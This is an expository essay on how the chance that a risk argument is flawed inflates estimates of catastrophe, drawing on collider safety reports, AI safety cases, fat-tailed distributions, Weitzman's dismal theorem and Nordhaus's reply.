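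The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1 March 1954, at Los Alamos, expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15. They understood the relevant nuclear physics, but their model of the explosion left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers were able physicists who knew that the stakes were high, so expertise and care do not rule out errors in a model.

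Calculation errors can be very simple. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones. Errors can also stay hidden for years. A search routine in the standard Java libraries contained a bug for nine years before anyone found it, because it caused trouble only with very large lists. Such errors are a concern for estimates of catastrophic risk, which rely on models and software under conditions far from those in which people have tested them.

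### How often arguments are flawed

Ord and colleagues used retractions, the formal withdrawals of published papers, to estimate P(not A). In a large database of biomedical research, the raw rate was about 6 in 100,000. Less prominent journals get less scrutiny, however, and a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between one in a thousand and one in a hundred if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the best ones. On this evidence, the worked example's figure of one in a thousand is, if anything, too low, since not all flawed papers are retracted.

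Ord and colleagues estimated how often people make calculation errors by looking at hospitals, where staff work out drug doses and a mistake can kill. Across several studies, the median error rate was about 5 percent of drug administrations, and 15 to 40 percent of those errors concerned the dose, so the dose was wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are better by many orders of magnitude. They consider one error per thousand simple calculations a reasonable estimate.

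Neither comparison is exact. Between 1982 and 2002, 62 percent of retractions were for unintentional errors, so counting only those would lower the range to roughly 0.6 to 6 in a thousand. Physicists may also make fewer serious errors than biomedical researchers. A paper about the destruction of the Earth attracts more hostile readers than an ordinary article, which helps to expose mistakes, but its authors may hope for a particular answer. The step from the dosing figures of 1 or 2 percent down to a tenth of a percent is a judgment that no study of risk analysts supports.

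A larger problem is that many errors do no harm. Ord and colleagues cite a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which about 11 percent of the statistical results were wrong, mostly through rounding and copying. Their own paper calls the Mars Climate Orbiter the Mars Climate "Observer", which doesn't affect its argument. P(not A) therefore depends on what counts as a flaw. If any error counts, P(not A) is high, but the fallback probability should be close to the reported figure, because most errors leave the answer almost unchanged. If only errors that could overturn the conclusion count, P(not A) is lower and the fallback probability is higher. Combining the high P(not A) from the first definition with the high fallback probability from the second exaggerates the risk.

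Johnson (2017), in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, comes close to doing this. Johnson, a legal scholar, asks how a court should judge an experiment that might be catastrophic. He applies the same statistics to the safety assessment of a particle collider and gives it "something like a one-in-10 or one-in-100 chance" of being in error. The one-in-ten figure is the rate of statistical errors, most of which are harmless. He also describes it as the share of articles with flawed results, whereas Ord and colleagues give it as the share of results that are flawed. He does add that a flawed assessment would not make the collider dangerous.

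### The collider reports

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, smashes gold nuclei together. Before it opened, some people feared that it might create *strangelets*, hypothetical lumps of matter containing a type of quark that ordinary nuclei lack. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract and absorb ordinary nuclei, growing until it had converted the whole planet.

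Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, tried to set an upper limit on the risk using evidence from astronomy. Cosmic rays include heavy nuclei that sometimes collide almost head-on in space, much as they do in the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC). If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, some would drift into the gas from which stars form and later consume the stars from within, ending in something like a supernova. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy, and they would have noticed a new kind that raised the total by half. From this the physicists calculated that the chance of any one collision producing a dangerous strangelet was less than 1 in 10¹⁹. RHIC was to produce about 2 × 10¹⁰ collisions a year, so the annual risk came out below 2 in a billion.

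Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the argument. If each had a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error in the model or the calculation, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent. They say that this would "easily overshadow" the 2 in a billion chance of disaster. Their conclusion is probably right, but it also depends on a judgment about the fallback probability, because 0.3 percent is only the chance of a flaw. Multiplying it by the fallback probability gives a chance of disaster, which exceeds 2 in a billion if the fallback probability is above about one in 1.5 million.

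Some of the steps are weak, and Kent (2000) had already listed several weak points in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*. He also anticipated the formula by arguing that a risk can be shown to be below some tiny figure only if the chance of error in each hypothesis behind the bound is at least that small. Physicists do not normally work to that standard, and in everyday research they rightly ignore an idea that has a 1 percent chance of being true.

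One hypothesis was that a strangelet would survive being slowed down in space if it started at less than a tenth of the speed of light. The bound depends on the cube of this critical speed, so if the speed were really a hundredth of the speed of light, the bound would be a thousand times weaker. Another hypothesis was that strangelets last long enough to end up in a star. If they decayed sooner, but slowly enough to do damage in a laboratory, the stars would provide no evidence about the risk. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, the safety review Brookhaven had requested, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues concede that the bound "evaporates" in this case.

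Dar and colleagues had made pessimistic choices throughout. They assumed, for example, that only collisions between the heaviest nuclei, at RHIC's energy or above, could produce strangelets. Such choices protect against bad parameter values, but not against a false premise or a mistake in reading the result. The physicists concluded that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. Kent pointed out that a risk of 2 in a billion a year over that period would add up to a high probability of destroying the Earth. But he also stressed that their figure is a bound, not an estimate. It is the largest risk compatible with the supernova record, and the true risk could be zero.

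Some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Johnson traces how the case for its safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future would have enough energy to make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the LHC would, under certain assumptions. A CERN group replied in 2003 that any such black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which theory predicts but nobody has observed. A pioneer of the theory questioned it the following year, and CERN commissioned new work, which appeared in 2008. Meanwhile, the safety argument for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) was found not to account for the fact that only people on surviving planets can look for evidence. Nobody noticed this flaw during that collider's first five years.

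This record is a closer comparison than retracted biomedical papers. It is very small, and critics have naturally drawn attention to the failures, but it gives little reason to think that such arguments fail only once in a thousand times. But none of the repairs revealed a real danger. The history therefore suggests a fairly high chance that an argument is flawed, and a low probability of catastrophe if it is.

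For the LHC, Ord and colleagues turned the formula around and asked what the two doubtful numbers would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. The destruction of the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the world population at the time. If l is the largest number of expected deaths that society would accept from the experiment, then 6.5 billion × P(X) must not exceed l. Since P(X) is at least as large as its second product, it follows that:

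P(X | not A) × P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × l

If l is 1,000 deaths and the chance of a flaw is only one in ten thousand, the fallback probability has to be below about 0.15 percent. Ord and colleagues thought it overly bold to assume a probability that low without an argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final. Kent guesses that most people would accept fewer than about ten certain deaths from such an experiment. With l at ten, the fallback probability would have to be below about one in 65,000, a hundred times lower.

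Kent reports that Álvaro de Rújula, one of the physicists behind the RHIC bound, objected to measuring the risk by expected deaths, calling it "absurd" to multiply the probability by the population of the world. Ord and colleagues reply that people who dispute expected values in such cases usually want to be more cautious, in which case expected deaths are a minimum measure of how bad the risk is. That seems right, but the inequality also leaves out the experiment's possible benefits. Kent allows that a collider has some small chance of leading to a discovery that saves many lives. That chance could matter when the risks are this small.

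### Where the outside view comes in

In the worked example, the reader chose one in a thousand for the fallback probability without giving a reason. The answer depends heavily on that choice. The table keeps the reported risk at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at one in a thousand:

| Fallback probability | Overall probability | Compared with the reported figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | the same |
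| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion | twice as high |
| 1 in a thousand | 1 in a million | 1,000 times as high |
| 1 in ten | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 times as high |

Once the second product dominates, the reported figure hardly matters. A more careful analysis that lowered it from one in a billion to one in a trillion would leave the last two rows almost unchanged. In a talk at Oxford, Michelangelo Mangano, an author of the 2008 LHC analysis, mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰. According to Johnson, this was the chance that a certain white dwarf star would have survived if the laws of physics allowed the LHC to make dangerous black holes. Even a one in ten thousand chance that the argument is flawed, and a one in a million chance of catastrophe if it is, would give a risk of one in ten billion, which is 10³⁰ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

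To choose a fallback probability, the reader has to imagine learning that the argument is wrong, but not how, and ask what would then be reasonable to believe. The details of the case would be a much less reliable guide, so it is natural to turn to the record of comparable cases. If the councillor discovered that the engineers had made a serious mistake, she would think of the plant simply as an industrial plant of a new kind. If about one in a thousand of these had a disastrous leak in a given year, and she put the chance of a serious mistake at one in a hundred, the second product would be one in 100,000. Her total would be about 11 in a million, compared with the engineers' one in a million, and most of it would come from the fallback probability, even though she gave that a weight of only 1 percent.

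For a collider, the record is much less helpful. One possible reference class is experiments that physicists suspected could destroy the world through a specific mechanism. It has only a few members, including the atomic bomb and the colliders, and none of the suspected disasters occurred. So short a record fits a fallback probability of one in a hundred about as well as one in a million. The enormous class of all physics experiments would give a tiny frequency, but almost none of those experiments had a suspected way of destroying anything.

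When one argument that a catastrophe is unlikely fails, others may still hold. Jaffe and colleagues note that the assumptions that would defeat their evidence from cosmic rays "would not make dangerous strangelet production at RHIC more likely". If strangelets decay before they reach a star, the supernova record no longer puts an upper limit on the risk, but there are still theoretical reasons to doubt that a collider could make negatively charged strangelets.

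It therefore matters which argument A refers to. If A is only the argument from supernovae, physics still supports a low fallback probability. If A is every argument physicists have made for safety, a flaw that undermines them all is much less likely, but very little would remain on which to base a fallback probability. Ord and colleagues leave this open when they call 0.15 percent too low to assume without argument, and a higher figure needs an argument just as much. Their inequality shows how much depends on a number that nobody has justified, not that the LHC was too dangerous to run.

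### Adding independent arguments

An analyst can reduce this doubt by finding a second argument for the same conclusion. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the probability of catastrophe when both are flawed is still one in a thousand, the risk from flaws falls from one in a million to one in a billion.

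Giddings and Mangano's 2008 LHC analysis makes three arguments in sequence. First, several physical theories imply that any black hole the collider made would decay almost immediately. Second, if black holes do not decay, current physics suggests that they would not lose their electric charge either. Cosmic rays striking the Earth would also create charged black holes, which would get stuck there, so the Earth's survival is evidence that charged ones are not dangerous. Third, if both arguments fail, a stable, neutral black hole would either grow too slowly to threaten the Earth within the planet's natural lifetime, or grow so fast that similar black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure, in which each argument covers part of the doubt left by the one before.

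The benefit depends on the arguments being independent. Suppose there is a one in ten thousand chance that a shared assumption is false and defeats both arguments. The chance that both fail is then about one in ten thousand, a hundred times higher than if their flaws were independent, and adding a third argument with the same assumption would barely help. Kent raises this problem for combining the theoretical arguments about RHIC with the evidence from the Moon and stars. That evidence also relies on theory, so both could fail if physicists were wrong about how strangelets behave.

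People can also be a source of shared error. Johnson notes that all five members of the group that assessed the LHC's safety were physicists from CERN's theory division, and that one of them had co-written the paper its report relied on. Repeated review does not always catch errors. A magnet for the LHC burst during a test in 2007 because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, which four engineering reviews had also missed.

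A second effect reduces the benefit of adding arguments. One argument may fail because of an ordinary mistake, but if three quite different ones fail, physics is probably stranger than anyone thought, which makes the catastrophe more plausible. The fallback probability should therefore rise with the number of failed arguments.

Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team assess the risk while another plays devil's advocate and tries to show that a risk exists. Kent deliberately took the second role in his 2000 paper. If a model also predicts smaller and more frequent accidents, analysts can check those predictions against experience.

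### Confidence in safety cases

Engineers face this problem in practice when they write a *safety case*, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to quantify how much to trust one. They examined a small part of a published template for arguing that an advanced AI system does not pose an unacceptable risk of cyberattacks. This part supports the claim that people could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take the system offline within seven days.

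The fragment has seven components, all of which have to be right. Three concern how well the evidence supports a particular claim, and four concern whether a step in the reasoning holds. Barrett and colleagues combined them in two ways. The product method multiplies the seven probabilities, assuming they are independent. The sum-of-doubts method adds the probabilities that each component is wrong and subtracts the total from one. With made-up but plausible inputs, such as 60, 90 and 80 percent for the three pieces of evidence, the product method gave an overall confidence of about 20 percent. The sum-of-doubts method gave a negative number, which they rounded up to zero.

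Barrett and colleagues then calculated how much confidence each of the seven components needs for the fragment as a whole to reach 95 percent. The answer is about 99.3 percent, whichever method one uses. A complete safety case is much larger, and if it had seventy such components, each would need about 99.93 percent. They doubt that anyone can justify such figures for judgments about an uncertain future, although they found that trying to produce the numbers can improve the case.

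Their paper mistakenly states that the sum of the doubts is exact when the doubts are independent, but the sum is exact only when no two of them can be true at once. The mistake is harmless because the sum gives a valid lower limit on confidence either way.

Twenty percent confidence in a safety argument does not mean an 80 percent chance of harm, because the system may well be safe even if the argument is wrong. Barrett and colleagues compare their measure to the record of a forecaster who predicts sunshine and is right 19 times out of 20, but a wrong forecast of sunshine always means that the day was not sunny. Estimating the risk again requires the fallback probability, which is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is wrong. Depending on that probability, even high confidence can be inadequate. Suppose a safety case concludes that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, and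 deserves 95 percent confidence. If the fallback probability is 1 percent, the 5 percent of doubt contributes a risk of one in 2,000, which is 500 times the figure in the safety case.

Barrett and colleagues point out that their fragment needs every component to be right, and that several different arguments for the same claim might give better results. Each extra step in a chain adds a way for the argument to fail, whereas an extra independent argument adds another way to support the claim. They think it is still an open question whether a realistic safety case could reach the confidence that a catastrophic risk demands. They also recommend that critics from outside the company look for flaws, which is the role of a devil's advocate.

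### Objections

Some object that doubt about an argument makes the estimate less certain without making it higher, since the mistake could go either way. For high estimates this is correct. Rearranging the formula shows how far the doubt moves the estimate:

P(X) − P(X | A) = P(not A) × (P(X | not A) − P(X | A))

Allowing for a possible flaw in the argument always moves the estimate towards the fallback probability. Suppose an analyst argues that a catastrophe is 95 percent likely, the argument has a 10 percent chance of being flawed, and the fallback probability is 20 percent. The overall probability is 0.9 × 95 plus 0.1 × 20, or 87.5 percent, so the chance of escaping the catastrophe rises from 5 to 12.5 percent. If the chance of a flaw were 40 percent, the probability of catastrophe would fall to 65 percent. In Ord and colleagues' examples, the correction always raises the estimate because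 almost any fallback probability is higher than a reported risk of one in a billion. Anyone who accepts their correction for colliders should also accept it for a confident prediction of disaster.

Another objection is that the argument would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that even dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answer that there is no plausible way it would, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the two risks cancel. Some defenders of the LHC mocked its critics in a similar way. One physicist said there was a tiny probability that the collider would make dragons that might eat us. Johnson calls this a straw man, because quantum mechanics gives almost any event a minuscule chance, whereas the critics had a specific worry, drawn from published theory, about what the collider might produce.

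The reply works for pencils and dragons, but it makes the boundary seem clearer than it is. Someone can always describe another mechanism, and if each one were given a fallback probability of one in a thousand, the objection would succeed. A mechanism therefore needs some support before the formula is applied, and somebody has to judge how much. Jaffe and colleagues make this point about physics when they write that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Kent is not persuaded by the worry that strict standards would bring science to a halt. He suggests waiting until someone identifies actual cases in which they would cause trouble, and thinks that more theoretical work and a cautious start to the experiments could have lowered the RHIC bounds considerably.

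Ord and colleagues acknowledge that their argument applies to itself. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that they are wrong and that readers should take reported probabilities at face value. For the report of one in a billion, the answer is then 0.9 × one in a billion plus 0.1 × one in a million, or about one in ten million. That is a tenth of what their method gives, but still a hundred times the reported figure. This calculation is correct, but the numbers people put into the formula are far more doubtful than the formula, which follows from the axioms of probability and is about as safe as anything in the subject. If the example had assumed a one in a million chance of catastrophe when the argument behind the estimate is wrong, the method would give two in a billion, even for a reader who fully accepted the method.

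## How doubt about the error margin raises extreme risks

Analysts can understate an extreme risk by treating their margin of error as known, even if the rest of their argument is sound. Suppose the plant's outer vessel bursts at a pressure of 25 bar. The engineers think the highest pressure each year follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 20 bar and a standard deviation of 1 bar. A burst then requires a pressure at least five standard deviations above the mean, which has a probability of 0.29 in a million in any given year.

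Now suppose the engineers think the standard deviation, or spread, is equally likely to be 0.8 or 1.2 bar, so their best estimate is still 1 bar. If it is 0.8, a burst is practically impossible. If it is 1.2, then 25 bar is only 4.2 standard deviations above the average, and the probability of a burst is about 15 in a million. The average of the two probabilities is 7.7 in a million, about 27 times the original figure, while the chance of exceeding 21 bar barely changes.

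| Pressure exceeded | Probability if the spread is 1 bar | Probability if it is 0.8 or 1.2 bar | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 21 bar | 15.9% | 15.4% | 0.97 |
| 22 bar | 2.3% | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 23 bar | 0.13% | 0.31% | 2.3 |
| 24 bar | 32 in a million | 215 in a million | 6.8 |
| 25 bar | 0.29 in a million | 7.7 in a million | 27 |
| 26 bar | 1 in a billion | 143 in a billion | 145 |

The two possible errors have very unequal effects on the chance of a burst. Raising the spread from 1 to 1.2 bar adds about 15 in a million, while lowering it to 0.8 can remove at most 0.29 in a million, which is the entire chance at a spread of 1 bar. A graph of the probability against the spread therefore curves upwards, or is *convex*. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function over several inputs is higher than its value at the average input.

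The graph curves the other way nearer the centre. For a normal distribution, a small doubt about the spread raises the chance of exceeding a level only if that level is more than √2 (about 1.4) standard deviations above the average. Between the average and that point, as at 21 bar, the doubt lowers the chance. Doubt about the spread also lowers the probability of anything almost certain. For example, the vessel's chance of surviving the year falls from 99.99997 to 99.9992 percent.

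A small part of the increase comes from the variance (the square of the standard deviation), which averages 1.04 over the two cases, making the pressure slightly more variable overall. *The Future Has Thicker Tails than the Past* (Taleb, 2012) describes a way to keep the variance fixed, which here means pairing the standard deviation of 0.8 with one of 1.17 instead of 1.2. The chance of a burst still rises about 16 times, so most of the increase comes from a change in the distribution's shape. The distribution now has a *fat tail*, meaning that it gives extreme outcomes more probability than a normal distribution would.

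Doubt about the average has a different effect. If the yearly peak is equally likely to average 19.5 or 20.5 bar, with a spread of 1 bar around either figure, the chance of a burst rises about sixfold. But the distribution's kurtosis, a common measure of how fat its tails are relative to its overall spread, falls slightly below that of a normal distribution. Taleb notes that kurtosis can also fall when both the average and the spread are in doubt.

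### Learning the spread from few observations

The engineers' two possible spreads were arbitrary. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) shows what happens when people have to learn the spread from data. Suppose they have n independent observations from a normal distribution with known average μ and unknown spread s.

They start by giving each possible spread a weight proportional to s⁻ᵏ, where k represents the strength of their prior knowledge. Weitzman chose this form because it does not depend on the unit of measurement. The probability of the data for a given s is proportional to s⁻ⁿ × exp(−nv/2s²), where v is the average squared distance of the observations from μ. Multiplying the two gives the weight of each spread after the data. To forecast the next observation y, one averages the normal distribution over all spreads using those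 weights:

f(y) ∝ ∫ (1/s) exp(−(y − μ)²/2s²) × s⁻⁽ⁿ⁺ᵏ⁾ exp(−nv/2s²) ds

The two exponentials combine into exp(−A/2s²), where A = nv + (y − μ)². Measuring s in units of √A then moves everything that depends on y outside the integral, as A raised to the power −(n + k)/2. After dividing by a constant, the forecast is:

f(y) ∝ [1 + (y − μ)²/nv] raised to the power −(n + k)/2

This is a *Student t distribution*, which has fatter tails when it has fewer degrees of freedom. The exponent implies n + k − 1 degrees of freedom, although Weitzman's text gives n + k. Far from the average, the density falls only as a power of the distance, so each doubling of the distance divides it by about 2ⁿ⁺ᵏ. For a normal density, each doubling divides it by a larger factor than the last.

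If the engineers have ten years of readings with a measured spread of 1 bar, and k is 1, their chance of a burst is about 270 in a million, or about 940 times what the normal distribution gives. With a hundred years of readings, it is about 1.2 in a million, which is still four times the normal figure. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the normal distribution's. Even with a hundred years of readings, the t distribution gives a pressure above 30 bar a probability millions of times higher than the normal distribution does, though both probabilities are tiny.

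### The crash of 1987

On 19 October 1987, the Dow Jones index of American shares fell 22.6 percent. This was a "20-sigma" event under the models of the time, twenty standard deviations from the average. A normal distribution gives a fall of that size a probability of about 3 in 10⁸⁹ on any one day.

A flawed model is a far more credible explanation for the crash than bad luck. Suppose that before the crash someone was almost certain of the normal model and gave a fat-tailed alternative only a one in a million chance. Under that alternative, such a day happens about once in 38,000 trading days, or roughly every 145 years. After the crash, the odds in favour of the alternative would have been about 10⁷⁸ to one. Nearly all the probability of the event came from the possibility that the normal model was wrong, as in the formula for flawed arguments.

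A modest doubt about the spread, with the true value equally likely to be 20 percent higher or lower than estimated, would have raised the probability of the crash to only about 6 in 10⁶³. To make the crash a once-a-century event in the model, an analyst would have had to multiply the spread by about five. A spread that large would have ruined the model's forecasts for ordinary days, which the original normal distribution described fairly well.

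A Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom and the original standard deviation avoids this problem and gives the figure of once in 38,000 days. The value of three was chosen after the crash, so the fit is unimpressive as a prediction. But the normal distribution was visibly wrong before the crash, because daily records going back to 1915 already contained many changes far too large for it.

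### The dismal theorem

Weitzman applied the t distribution to the economic damage from climate change about two centuries from now. Let C be future consumption as a fraction of today's, and let Y be the natural logarithm of C. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who have little. Weitzman sets this value, called the *marginal utility*, at C⁻ᵑ, where η measures aversion to risk. If η is 2, the value he considers plausible, halving consumption makes an extra unit worth four times as much.

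The benefit of protecting future consumption depends on the average of this value over all possible futures. If Y has a normal distribution with a known spread, the average is finite. If people have to learn the spread from data, so that Y has a t distribution, the average is infinite however much data they have.

The infinity arises because, as outcomes get worse, the value of an extra unit eventually rises faster than the probability falls. When Y goes from −10 to −20, the value rises by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million. After ten observations, with k at 1, the probability density falls by a factor of only about 2¹¹, or 2,048. After a hundred observations, each doubling of Y divides the density by about 2.5 × 10³⁰, and the value rises by more than that only if the doubling starts beyond a Y of about −35. At that point consumption is less than a quadrillionth of today's, so the infinity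 depends on outcomes in which nobody could be alive.

Weitzman therefore set a floor on consumption, below which society dies. The floor depends on a parameter λ, which represents how much consumption society would give up to reduce the risk of its own end. λ resembles the "value of a statistical life" that economists infer from what people pay to avoid small risks of dying. With η at 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of today's consumption, or about 1 percent when λ is 100 and about 0.1 percent when λ is 1,000.

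Weitzman's *dismal theorem* states that, for any fixed n and k, the expected value of an extra unit of consumption grows without limit as λ grows. A one in 10,000 chance of consumption falling to a floor of 1 percent of today's level adds about as much to this expected value as the certainty of staying at today's level. With a floor of 0.1 percent, a one in a million chance adds as much. If λ is fixed, the expected value converges to the correct figure as data accumulate. But no finite amount of data makes the answer independent of λ, and nobody knows what λ should be.

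The proof assumes that the initial weights on large spreads fall no faster than a power of s, that risk aversion does not vanish as consumption approaches zero, and that prior knowledge sets no limit on the possible damage. Weitzman accepts that changing any of these assumptions can remove the infinity, but he objects that the result will then be a large number that depends on "parameters that we really do not understand".

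The climate also has a physical source of convexity. The eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is roughly 1.2/(1 − g) degrees Celsius, where g measures how strongly warming reinforces itself. A study that Weitzman used suggested that gases released from warming soils would add about 0.067 to g. That would raise 3 degrees of warming to 3.6, 7 degrees to 11.5, and 10 degrees to 22.6.

From 22 published studies, he estimated a 5 percent chance that the figure without these gases is above 7 degrees and a 1 percent chance that it is above 10. After adding the gases and rounding down, he estimated a 5 percent chance of more than 10 degrees of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20. He calls these figures "wildly uncertain", and they are now dated. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 assessment put the upper end of its "very likely" range for the figure without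 these gases at 5 degrees, though it had less confidence in that end than in the lower one.

### Nordhaus's reply

The economist William Nordhaus accepted that the choice of distribution matters, but he argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions, which many uncertain situations do not meet. He developed this reply in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), using the example of a building code that keeps houses away from an earthquake fault.

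Suppose planners require a distance of 100 metres when they consider only earthquakes with at least a 1 percent chance per year. They repeat the analysis with earthquakes down to 0.1 percent, then 0.01 percent, and so on. In many cases the required distance soon stops changing much. Nordhaus uses the term *weak tail dominance* for cases where rare events change the required distance a lot but it still settles, and *strong tail dominance* for cases where it never settles. Under strong tail dominance, the required distance would keep growing to 200 metres, 400, 1,000 and beyond, and no distance would be best.

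Nordhaus shows that fat tails alone do not produce strong tail dominance. Suppose that, as consumption c approaches zero, its probability density falls in proportion to cᵏ (this k is unrelated to Weitzman's). The expected value of an extra unit of consumption is then finite when k is greater than η − 1. If η is 2, it is finite for a k of 1.5 and infinite for a k of 0.5, though both distributions are fat-tailed by Nordhaus's definition. Weitzman gets a stronger result by giving the logarithm of consumption a t distribution. Nordhaus points out that this is a further assumption. It makes near-zero consumption more likely than any power law for consumption itself would.

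Nordhaus also objects to the assumption that the value of consumption has no upper limit as consumption approaches zero. Under that assumption, society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of an impact were 10⁻¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. Real societies tolerate tiny risks of total ruin when preventing them would be extremely expensive. Nordhaus adds that the theorem leaves out policy. The distribution of asteroid impacts might have a very fat tail, but if nobody can stop the worst ones, the tail makes no difference to what anyone should do.

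Nordhaus also looked for evidence that climate change meets the theorem's conditions. He argued that data on ancient climates set a secure, though fairly high, upper limit on how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide. He also found that the distribution of falls in consumption in two databases of past economic disasters did not have a fat enough tail to trigger the theorem. He concluded that nobody had yet found a clear case of strong tail dominance.

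His case against an infinite answer is convincing, but Weitzman does not rely on the answer being infinite. Under weak tail dominance, the answer is finite but can still depend heavily on outcomes whose probabilities nobody can measure. Past economic disasters also provide limited evidence about a level of warming that no economy has experienced.

### Which possibilities to count

In *Methodologies of Uncertainty*, Dethier argues that the economists Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree less about evidence than about which possibilities an economic analysis should count. Both think climate change is very unlikely to cause the collapse of civilisation, but say they do not know how unlikely. Nordhaus took this ignorance as a reason to leave collapse out of the calculation, while Weitzman took it as a reason to include collapse, because its probability might not be negligible.

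Dethier compares this to a dispute among philosophers over *higher-order uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about what one ought to believe. Suppose you have added up a bill and then learn that someone may have given you a drug that impairs arithmetic. Your sum may be wrong, even though you have learned nothing new about the bill. Some philosophers, called "splitters", think you can sometimes keep your confidence in the sum while doubting that you ought to have it. "Bridgers" think the doubt should lower your confidence. Nordhaus resembles a splitter and Weitzman a bridger.

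Unlike the philosophers, the economists also have to consider what is practical. Dethier reports that Nordhaus thinks committees with varied expertise can judge the full range of uncertainties better than a single modeller can. Nordhaus would base policy on current best guesses and revise it as surprises arrive. That is reasonable only if a surprise would leave time to revise the policy, and the releases of gas that worry Weitzman might not leave that time.

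Dethier's reading explains why technical work on the theorem has settled so little, but it goes slightly too far. The limits that Nordhaus draws from ancient climates are evidence that could rule out part of the tail. Evidence cannot determine how to treat the rest, and even leaving it out means assigning it a probability of zero.

As Dethier points out, the reasoning that gives climate change a fat tail also applies to nuclear war and other possible causes of collapse. Reducing the risk of a climate catastrophe from 1 percent to zero is worth a great deal if nothing else threatens civilisation, but much less if something else will probably destroy it anyway. A fatter tail for every danger therefore does not automatically justify spending more on any one of them.

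### Errors on errors

In Weitzman's model, more data would thin the tail. Taleb and Cirillo (2019), in *Branching epistemic uncertainty and thickness of tails*, consider forecasts for which no more data will arrive. They argue that any estimate has an error rate, which is itself an estimate with its own error rate, and so on without end.

Taleb and Cirillo give the example of an event whose probability is estimated at exactly zero. They conclude that if the estimate has an error of 1 percent, the true probability must be more than 1 percent. That does not follow, because if the probability is equally likely to be zero or 1 percent, the average is half a percent.

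Their main model is a branching tree. The true spread is σ(1 + ε₁) or σ(1 − ε₁), with equal probability, where ε₁ is the error rate. Each branch then splits again, multiplying the spread by 1 + ε₂ or 1 − ε₂. After n layers there are 2ⁿ possible spreads, and the forecast is the average of the 2ⁿ normal distributions. If the error rate is 20 percent in each of the first two layers, the plant's spread could be 1.44, 0.96 (by two routes) or 0.64 bar. The chance of a burst is then about 225 times the original, compared with 27 times after one layer.

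If the error rate is the same in every layer, the variance of the forecast is:

σ² × (1 + ε²)ⁿ

The variance grows without limit as n increases, however small ε is. The tail probability grows much faster than the variance because it depends heavily on the largest spreads. The table gives the chance of exceeding a threshold as a multiple of the chance under the original normal distribution.

| Threshold in standard deviations | 1% error, 5 layers | 1% error, 25 layers | 10% error, 5 layers | 10% error, 25 layers |
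| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1.02 | 1.09 | 2.7 | 8.6 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 146 | 5,321 |
| 10 | 7 | 3,347 | 1.09 × 10¹² | 3.62 × 10¹⁸ |

Taleb and Cirillo attribute the larger ratios to the 1 percent error rate, but a recalculation shows that they come from the 10 percent rate. The largest ratio is also less alarming than it looks, because it starts from a tiny probability. The normal distribution gives a ten-standard-deviation event a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴, and 25 layers of uncertainty raise it to about 28 in a million.

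The variance also grows slowly. At an error rate of 10 percent, it takes 70 layers to double. Taleb and Cirillo stress that even an error rate of 0.00001 percent eventually makes the variance infinite, but at that rate doubling would take about 70 trillion layers.

Error rates can also shrink from one layer to the next. If the first is 20 percent and each later one is nine tenths of the one before, the variance settles at 1.23 times its original value as layers are added. The average fourth power of the distance from the mean, which measures the weight of the extremes, settles at 3.3 times its original value. The tail is fatter than it was, but it stops growing. For the variance to settle, the squares of the error rates must have a finite sum, so it is not enough for each rate to be smaller than the last. Rates that fall in proportion to 1/√i, where i is the number of the layer, shrink too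 slowly, while rates that fall in proportion to 1/i shrink fast enough.

With many layers, Taleb and Cirillo obtain a Student t distribution, the same family that Weitzman derived from limited data. They show that the layers make the precision (one divided by the variance) roughly lognormal, then replace the lognormal with a similar distribution, the gamma, to get an exact solution. This substitution overstates the far tail, because extreme outcomes come from very low precision, where the gamma gives more probability than the lognormal. Taleb and Cirillo argue instead that the true tail must be even fatter than the t distribution's, because the lognormal gives more probability to very high precision.

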